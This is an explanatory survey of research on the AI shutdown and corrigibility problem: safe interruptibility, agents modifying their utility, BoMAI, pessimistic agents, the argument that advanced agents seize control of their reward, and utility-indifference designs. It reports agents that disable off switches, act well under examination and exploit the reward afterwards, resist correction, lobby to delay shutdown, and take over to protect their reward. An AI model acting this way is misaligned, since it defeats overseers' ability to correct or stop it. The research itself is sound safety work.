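*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that the guarantee breaks down when agents learn alongside each other. In its example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but it learns that following closely makes the journey faster, and this keeps Adam from using his brake.

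The original definition also compares an agent with the optimal policy, and with several learners there may be no such policy, because the best behaviour for each depends on the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore required only that interruptions leave each step of learning undisturbed. Their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions, for any triggers and any interruption policies. First, there must be some sequence of θ that rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, for every agent i:

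$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t\big)$$

Given the current tables, state and action, the next table must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Interruptions can still send agents to some states more often than others, and if the agents could settle into several stable patterns, this can determine which one they reach.

Whether agents meet the definition depends on what each one records. A joint-action learner observes every agent's actions and keeps a value for each combination of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such learners meet the definition if they explore enough and their update rule, like that of Q-learning, does not directly depend on θ. An independent learner records only its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

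Their counterexample has two agents, A and B, who each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and picks at random 20% of the time. When A plays 0, B matches it 10% of the time. If interruptions then force B to play 1 with probability 0.5, the match rate falls to 5%, and A lowers its estimate of action 0 although the game has not changed. A joint-action learner, which estimates a value for each pair of actions, would avoid this because (0, 0) gives a reward of 1 and (0, 1) a reward of 0, however often each pair occurs. But its table grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations in every state.

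For independent learners, the remedy is to discard every step on which any agent was interrupted. In the example, the remaining steps again show a match rate of 10%. This requires every agent to receive a signal at each step showing whether any of them was interrupted. The chance of an interruption must also depend only on the state and the actions, not on their outcome. Suppose a robot on a ledge slips on one step in ten, and the operator intervenes exactly when it slips. If the robot discards those steps, it learns that it never slips. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can itself introduce bias, and El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition excludes this case. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proofs cover agents that store their values in tables. They expected that neural networks might overfit the states into which interruptions push the agents, and left that problem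 for later work.

### The off switch in a gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their environments are small grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. In the off-switch environment, the short route runs through a corridor with an interruption tile, which half the time holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but the detour to it adds four steps.

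The short route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the agent is not interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29. The detour to press the button always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward presses it. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that takes the short route anyway, so they scored safety only by the reward from uninterrupted episodes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* trained two deep learning agents, both recent at the time, for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy as Sarsa does, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted. An interruption replaces the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up that leaves it in place. Rainbow's result depended on a change to the code that made it learn from the move up. If it had learned from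 the move left, it would have treated the interruption as a property of the corridor.

Another environment shows a drawback of the same trait. The agent can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to the gold, but afterwards 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow picks up the whisky because it values the route to the gold as if it could still follow it. A version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update learned to walk around the flask.

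### Actions that others modify

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model both cases together. A modified-action Markov decision process is an MDP with an added function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent a person who overrides the agent, a filter that blocks some actions, a damaged motor or the effect of whisky. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other states.

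In an ordinary MDP, the usual goals of learning algorithms all lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt proved that they come apart once something modifies the actions:

- Maximising total reward, as evolution strategies do by trying many policies and keeping what scores best, leads to the best policy given the modifications. The agent may steer towards states where it faces fewer of them, or adopt a policy that does not set them off.
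- Q-learning ignores the modifications. Its equation contains the rewards, the transitions and the best next action, but not $P_A$, so its solution is the optimal policy of the unmodified MDP.
- Sarsa has two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's correction, and ignores modifications. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action carried out. It allows for modifications at later steps but not at the current one.

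They also proved that Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa converge to these solutions if the agent visits every state and action infinitely often. Modifications can prevent that, and empirical Sarsa may have no solution to converge to. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns from its own current behaviour ("on-policy") or can learn from other behaviour ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa contradicts that explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

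In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent and aborts the task if the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, which gives a reward of −3. The table shows the policies each algorithm learned in all 100 runs, the average reward calculated from the figures above, and each algorithm's behaviour in versions of the two gridworlds.

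| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

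Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well while being examined and exploiting the flaw in the reward function afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argued that the two lowest-scoring agents are preferable because the supervisor always catches them and so learns that the reward function is flawed. The off-switch result is slightly less clear than the table suggests because virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, which they attributed to instability from a fixed learning rate.

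No algorithm in the table handles both gridworlds correctly, but a designer can get both right by choosing which action the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, it treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper, redrew Langlois and Everitt's causal diagram to make clear that the agent's decisions depend on the state and cannot depend on the modification itself.

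### Agents that know about the button

Safe interruptibility guarantees that interruptions during training do not bias what an agent learns. The guarantee does not cover an agent that already knows about the button and plans around it. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for the two-state process, where the policy that is best given the interruptions is not safely interruptible. A robot that knew the supervisor's habits and maximised its reward would stay in the corridor from the first day. Like utility indifference, safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to protect the button, so a Q-learning agent would step on the gridworld's button if it lay on the shortest route.

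Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the off-switch grid to language models that write out their whole route in advance. The prompt explained the layout and mechanics but did not mention safety. In the episodes that ran without interruption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step detour past the button, whether it had a plain prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, or the chance to revise its approach after seeing its rewards. It took the short route once it also received a warning whenever it stepped on the button. The experiment had only three runs of nine episodes for each method, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear pattern. But the detour came from planning with knowledge of the button, so no correction to a learning rule would remove it.

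Good scores on this test can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models the grid without explaining its symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the safety measure, close to the maximum, because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. They then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the grids, not including the off-switch grid. Their training method, GRPO, compares whole attempts by their total reward. This resembles the reward maximisation that Langlois and Everitt analysed, so one would expect it to teach a model to press the button, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test this.

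Interruptions can also do harm after training. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the modified-action model to simulated drones that see only part of their surroundings and keep a memory of the flight, in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. During an override, the memory keeps updating from manoeuvres the drone did not choose, and collisions become more likely once it regains control. Not crediting the drone's policy in training for steps a supervisor flew did not solve the problem by itself. Three new designs give the network a signal that an override has occurred, and the best of them cut collisions after overrides by 74%. The overrides in training came at random times, so the drones had little incentive to learn to avoid them.

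"Interruptibility" later also took on a broader meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls that let them do so. The document advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where they do not depend on what the agent has learned.

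## Shutdown, self-modification and reward in theoretically ideal agents, 2016–2022

Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University studied agents that know about their shutdown button and plan as well as any agent could. Their standard model was AIXI, which Hutter set out in a 2005 book and reviewed in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each gets a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program. As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that make them most likely, and it takes the action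 with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

The group accepted this because nobody knew how engineers would build a generally intelligent system. A theorem about a perfect planner does not depend on the learning algorithms then in use. It also needs fewer assumptions about the world than Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning, which require that the agent can always return to every state.

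### Three ways to value a changed self

Omohundro had argued that an agent will protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this claim and proved that it holds for only one kind of agent. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported.

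In their model every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which overstates what a real system could do. What it chooses depends on how it values its future, and a programmer could write that calculation in three ways:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
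- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a change to itself will alter its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A two-step version shows the difference. In step one the agent makes a routine move and may also type the command. In step two it plays the deciding move. Its original utility function gives 1 for a win in step two and 0 for everything else. If the agent searches for the best move, it wins 80% of the time. Once its utility is always 1, every move looks equally good to it, so suppose that it picks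 carelessly and wins 10% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the agents expect these totals:

| Agent | If it types the command | If it does not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.1 | 0.8 | Leaves its goal alone |

The ignorant agent's estimate of 0.8 in the first column is wrong, because it would actually win only 10% of the time. It may accidentally wreck its own goal because it sees no difference.

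Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the maximum is optimal in every situation. The modified agent might then care only about surviving to keep collecting that maximum, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care about being shut down. They did not work out when each would happen. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

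A realistic agent's stability makes it hard to correct. Suppose the designers realise that they wanted a chess tutor that sometimes lets beginners win. By the agent's present utility function, its corrected self would be worth perhaps 0.3 and its unchanged self 0.8, so it would give up anything less than 0.5 to stop the designers from changing it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist having it changed. Their theorem does not strictly cover this case, because only the agent makes changes in their model, but the same arithmetic applies.

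The ignorant agent expects 0.8 whether or not it is corrected, so it has no reason to interfere with the correction. Like the Q-learning agent that ignored the interruption tile, it accepts correction because its predictions do not account for the correction.

A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will also prefer to stop learning. The Berkeley robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because it keeps one objective throughout and updates only its beliefs about what that objective requires. The theorem does not rule out reward tampering, in which the chess agent alters the chess program so that it reports wins. Everitt studied this problem later.

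### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture run forever without producing another output, and no general method can identify them all. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation and reward can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions. If AIXI gives one possible observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, it gives death a probability of 0.1.

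They proved that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The 0 follows from the missing probability and is not a separate assumption. An agent that knows its environment will therefore seek certain death if all rewards are negative, and avoid it if all rewards are non-negative and some other action is worth more than 0.

Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 0.7 per step, rest for 0.4 per step, or walk off a cliff. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward is worth ten times its size:

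| Change to every reward | Work | Rest | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | −3 | −6 | 0 |

Working is always worth 3 more than resting. Adding a constant to every reward preserves this difference, so in an environment without death it does not change what the agent does. The cliff's value stays fixed when the other rewards are shifted down, so the cliff goes from the worst option to the best. The cleaning robot from the first section also sought shutdown when its rewards were negative, but its designer had explicitly chosen a reward of 0 for the off state. With AIXI, a programmer who shifts the reward scale from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0, perhaps for convenience, turns a self-preserving agent into a self-destroying one.

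Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They granted that such an agent would be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. It would also violate the 2015 condition that an agent should not cause its own shutdown. After 2022, researchers returned to the idea of giving agents shutdown as a goal.

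AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident that its path is safe the longer it survives. If a risky environment kills the agent with a probability of 0.1 at every step, and a safe one is otherwise identical, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky one by 0.9. After 50 steps, those odds have fallen to about one two-hundredth of their starting value. No observation can raise them again, since the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI becomes certain it will not die on the path it is following, however dangerous that path is, though it may still believe that an action it has never tried would kill it. So if such an agent often works near a switch that people might press, and they never do, it will take the switch into account less and less when planning. But an agent that has always kept away from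 the switch may never go near it.

### A boxed agent with a short horizon

Everitt finished his doctoral thesis in 2018 and moved to DeepMind. He and Hutter wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which lists both of them at DeepMind and the Australian National University. Hutter also continued the work on ideal agents with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford.

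Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, addressed a flaw in AIXI. Its reward reaches it through some physical process, and a planner that could take control of that process would collect the maximum reward forever. They proposed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent with no incentive to do this. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode, so by the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward that counts.

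That argument assumes that BoMAI has an accurate model of the world, but it has to learn that model from experience. Two models might fit its past experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in a certain memory cell, which someone outside might tamper with later if the agent persuaded the operator to arrange it. An agent using the second model would have an incentive to influence the outside world.

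Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on memory. During an episode, each model may use only a fixed number ℓ of memory cells, and its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so the penalty favours models that treat that world as frozen until the door opens. They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. The main theorem is:

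$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model}\big) = 1$$

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign must use more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Cohen and colleagues defended the memory assumption with data from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where memory use grew with the size of the environment among agents that did better than the median. This is weak evidence for a claim about models of the whole world.

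They also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them. The probability that the mentor takes over falls to zero. They had only informal arguments about what BoMAI does before its models become benign, mainly that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

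The short horizon removes any reason to resist a shutdown between episodes. But if the operator leaves during an episode, the agent loses the remaining reward. With 20 steps left at an average reward of 0.8 per step, it would lose 16, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues thought that blackmailing the operator with a threat to harm the outside world would be ineffective, because the agent can reach that world only through the operator, who could simply do nothing after leaving. They returned to the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

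### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) dropped the boxed setup and changed how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

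Suppose an agent can take a familiar route worth 0.6 or try a new shortcut. It assigns probability 0.9 to a model in which the shortcut is worth 1, and 0.1 to one in which it is worth 0. An ordinary maximiser takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.9 on average. With β at 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the more probable model and also takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, it considers both models and takes the familiar route, because the shortcut's worst case is 0.

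An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it can leave any decision to a mentor. It does so when a sample from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do considerably better than the agent's own plan would in the worst case, or when that plan's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

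The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a model that matches reality until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the model among those it plans for, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of 0. If $w_E$ is the model's starting weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

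$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If the model starts with a weight of 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it. If the mentor never disables an off switch or builds a machine that ignores shutdown orders, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, unlike BoMAI's, which begins at some unknown episode. But it covers only first occurrences, and it does not make the agent obey a shutdown order. The agent also does not become a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter gave the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time. The mentor might have made any one of these choices, but would almost never produce the same pattern over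 time.

### The 2022 argument about the provision of reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (AI Magazine, 2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, a professor at Oxford, argued from stated assumptions for the general conclusion in the title, but did not prove it as a theorem. Cohen explained the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

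They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera sees. The argument needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Someone who has to play one unfamiliar video game after another must quickly work out what scores points.
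2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. Its starting beliefs do not overwhelmingly favour the box over the camera.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some plan would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A much more capable agent would probably beat people in any contest that it is possible to win.

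The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so the box hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent maximises what the camera sees. Leaving the paper there is not enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent could more easily change a value in its own memory. Cohen replied that this would also last only until someone shut the agent down, so it would still have to take control from people. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argued that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera, whether from asteroids or from people, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

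The assumptions about beliefs and planning matter most, because designers can influence them. Suppose that a test reduces the agent's reward by 5 units, that the camera hypothesis has a probability of one half, and that acting on it would add 0.3 per step if it is true. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from the test is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 150, so the agent runs it. With 10 steps left, the expected gain is only 1.5, so it does not. The conclusion therefore does not apply to short-horizon agents like BoMAI. According to Cohen, it does not apply to a chess program either, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games. The program would give the second hypothesis almost no weight and never test it. The pessimistic agent is designed to violate the planning assumption.

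Other replies try to block the conclusion without changing the agent's planning:

- *A button that marks false rewards.* A host suggested showing the agent some misleading papers in training and telling it that those rewards did not count. Cohen answered that the camera hypothesis would survive with a small amendment, "the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button". He thought that making the hypothesis more and more complicated in this way might work and was worth studying.
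- *Other advanced agents as guards.* Cohen expected the guards to want control of their own rewards too. A more capable agent could offer it to them in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.
- *The difficulty of taking over.* People have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, and this remains the least certain step, since the paper assumes that such a plan exists and does not describe one.

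### From ideal agents to trained ones

The best-known objection is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce an agent that seeks reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, may come to prefer the pizza to the reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. The essay does not cover AIXI, which seeks reward by definition.

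Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that a system facing unfamiliar tasks must infer what it should do from something it observes, and that it may be able to interfere with what it observes. He also doubted that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. The two positions partly concern different systems, since Turner's fits one whose goals became fixed in training and Cohen's fits one that works out its goal while in use. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a particular trained system resembles either.

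Two of the 2016 results have parallels in ordinary reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning programs assign a value of 0 to everything after an episode ends, so shifting the rewards below 0 can make a small trained agent seek the end of its episode, for the same reason as AIXI. In Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment, Q-learning behaved like an ignorant agent and evolution strategies like a realistic one.

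The safety guarantees for BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are harder to transfer. Both require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. This is easy to assume for AIXI, whose mixture is enormous, but a neural network may contain no exactly correct model. Carey had shown that this kind of error could stop the Berkeley robot from deferring. Cohen and Hutter hoped for practical approximations of pessimism. On the podcast, Cohen said he was trying to build one with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function along with its uncertainty, but was stuck on making it run efficiently.

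## Utility indifference: corrected designs and proofs, 2017–2021

A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, resists changes to its goals because it uses its current goals to judge what it would do after the change. Utility indifference keeps this way of judging but adds utility to offset what the agent expects to lose by accepting the correction. The 2015 version gave the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button after bad news and a reason to build machines that ignored the button. Over the next six years, Armstrong, Jessica Taylor and Holtman worked on better versions, and Holtman published a proof for his.

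### Three aims of indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separated three aims that earlier papers had run together:

- *Event-dependent rewards.* The agent's reward depends on an event, such as a button press, but the agent has no reason to make the event more or less likely.
- *Effective disbelief.* The agent acts as if some event will never happen.
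- *Seamless transition.* The agent pursues one reward function and later switches to another, without preparing for the switch or resisting it.

In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar to people wearing them. Half of the visitors are adults, and judging by looks whether a visitor is an adult gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot can check someone's ID, which reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't, a human checks the person 1% of the time, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

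The robot averages about 0.5 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. The wristband corresponds to the shutdown button because the robot controls a signal that is supposed to control the robot.

One remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change. But the robot would then ignore the real wristband, so a manager could not change its behavior by taking one away from a drunk adult. A shutdown button that worked this way would be useless.

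Another remedy keeps some real human control. A human checks the IDs of 1% of customers, and only the drinks the robot serves them count, at +1 if the ID is valid and −1 if it isn't. The robot cannot influence which customers the human checks and usually can't tell, so it treats everyone as if a human were going to check them.

Effective disbelief works in a similar way. Suppose an agent receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads and its ordinary reward on tails. Nothing it does can improve the heads case, so it plans only for tails and would bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that, if the agent cannot affect the coin, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes heads is impossible. Its actual beliefs stay accurate, as in Armstrong's earlier design.

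For a seamless transition from reward R to reward R′, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward at the moment of the switch:

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R')$$

When the agent's reward switches from R to R′, it receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have earned under R minus what it will earn under R′. In the concert example, each unearned wristband raises the robot's later income at the bar by 1 and lowers the corrective reward by 1, so the robot gains nothing from it and goes back to judging people by their looks. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

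They also noted that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own code, so it would have no reason to keep it. To fix this, they suggested subtracting slightly less than V(R′), which leaves the agent a small stake in its later job, and thought the theorem would probably still hold.

### Setting the button from outside

Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed causal indifference in 2016. The 2015 agent received a utility correction based on its expected utility *given that* nobody pressed the button. In the example with the coin and the button-pressing arm, an unpressed button was evidence of heads, so that expected utility was 10. Taylor's agent instead uses the expected utility if somebody outside the system set the button to "not pressed". This intervention gives no evidence about the coin, so the expected utility is 5, the average of 10 and 0.

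Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, writes this kind of outside intervention as do(). The intervention cuts the button off from its usual causes and leaves the rest of the world as it was.

It matters where the do() goes. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* pointed to an old formula by Soares that keeps the 2015 design and puts do() only inside the compensation. In the coin example, if the agent works out that compensation before the toss, it gets 10 after heads and a payment of 5 after tails. That averages 7.5, against 5 for doing nothing, so it still builds the arm. The arm becomes worthless if the agent scores every action entirely in worlds where someone outside has set the button:

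$$q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press});\,a] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press});\,a]$$

Here q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The first expectation is 5 and the second is 0 with or without the arm, so the agent won't spend anything on an arm.

This score also works for the construction machinery from 2015. When q is one half, the obedient software scores 5, and the disobedient software scores about −495 because it counts as −1,000 after a shutdown.

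The drawback is that the agent plans as if nothing it does could affect the button, so it has no reason to keep the wire to the button intact. In 2024, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (johnswentworth, 2024) combined two sub-agents with a veto each, one planning for do(no press) and the other for do(press). Taylor herself raised another problem in response, which was that such an agent would bet heavily that the button is unrelated to the person pressing it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. Everitt commented that the proposal seemed closely related to Taylor's own.

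### The car factory

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, second version 2020) returned to the compensating payment and tested it in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, and in each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. An electric car always earns 1. A petrol car earns 2 at first, but after several steps of debate, people decide against petrol cars and press a button that changes this to −2. If the agent does not interfere, they press it after step 6.

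The agent can also lobby to move the button press earlier or later, by an amount Holtman calls lobbying power. A step spent lobbying yields 9 petrol cars instead of 10. Holtman made the agent all-knowing by letting it run a copy of the simulated world before each decision, and he used a discount factor of 0.9.

The agent gets 20 utility for each step it spends building petrol cars and 10 for each step building electric cars, so delaying the button press by one step gains it 10. At a lobbying power of 0.6, each step of lobbying loses the agent 2 and gains it about 6 through the delay. The agent builds petrol cars for one step, lobbies for twelve and builds for one more, and the button is pressed after step 14. Even at a power of 0.1 it lobbies once, because the button can only be pressed between whole steps and a small delay is enough to gain a full step. At a power of 1.5 or more, the button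 is never pressed.

One fix is to raise the reward for electric cars after the press. At a power of 0.6, a reward of 2 per electric car stops the lobbying, because each step is then worth 20 both before and after the press. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still lobbies to delay the press. With a reward of 2.5, it lobbies twice to bring the press forward to after step 5, which loses 4 and gains 5.

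So the number has to be exactly right, and someone has to choose it before the factory opens. If people waited until the button was pressed, the agent would have a reason to try to influence their choice.

### A payment worked out at the press

Holtman credits Armstrong with the way out, which is to have the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes. If x is the state of the world at that moment, the payment is

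$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x)$$

V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward would earn from x onwards, and V_S(x) is what an agent with the post-press reward would earn. If the factory never closed, V_N would be 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and V_S would be 100. The compensating reward is the difference, 100. Added to the reward from electric cars, it brings the agent's total to 200, the same as without a press. Lobbying then lowers the agent's reward by 2 a step and gains nothing. In Holtman's simulations, at lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars.

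Holtman's formula is very close to the 2015 one but starts the calculation at a different point. Soares and colleagues calculated the compensating reward from the agent's last action before the button press. Holtman calculates it from the agent's current state, after the coin has landed. If it landed tails, continuing to run is worth 0, so the compensating reward is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm.

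Holtman also ran the 2015 formula in his factory, where it failed in a way that the original two-step model had not shown. His agent often knows for certain that the button press comes next, so the condition "given that nobody presses" has a probability of zero and the formula is undefined. When he set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied for delay again. When he removed the conditions from the formula, an agent with enough lobbying power made the press happen sooner. The formula replayed the last action, whose 9 petrol cars count as 18 under one reward and −18 under the other, so the agent received a bonus of 36 and had an incentive to get it sooner.

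The corrected agent ignores everything that will happen after the button press, even when it knows when that will be. In one run, it improves its petrol line at step 6, although the press follows immediately and it never uses the improvement. Holtman considers this a drawback of the design.

### What the proof covers

The proof has three steps:

1. Some time after the press, the agent's reward is simply the post-press reward, so it acts like an agent that has only that reward.
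2. Just after the press, the payment is a fixed number that no later action can change, so the agent still acts that way. Its total from this point is V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N.
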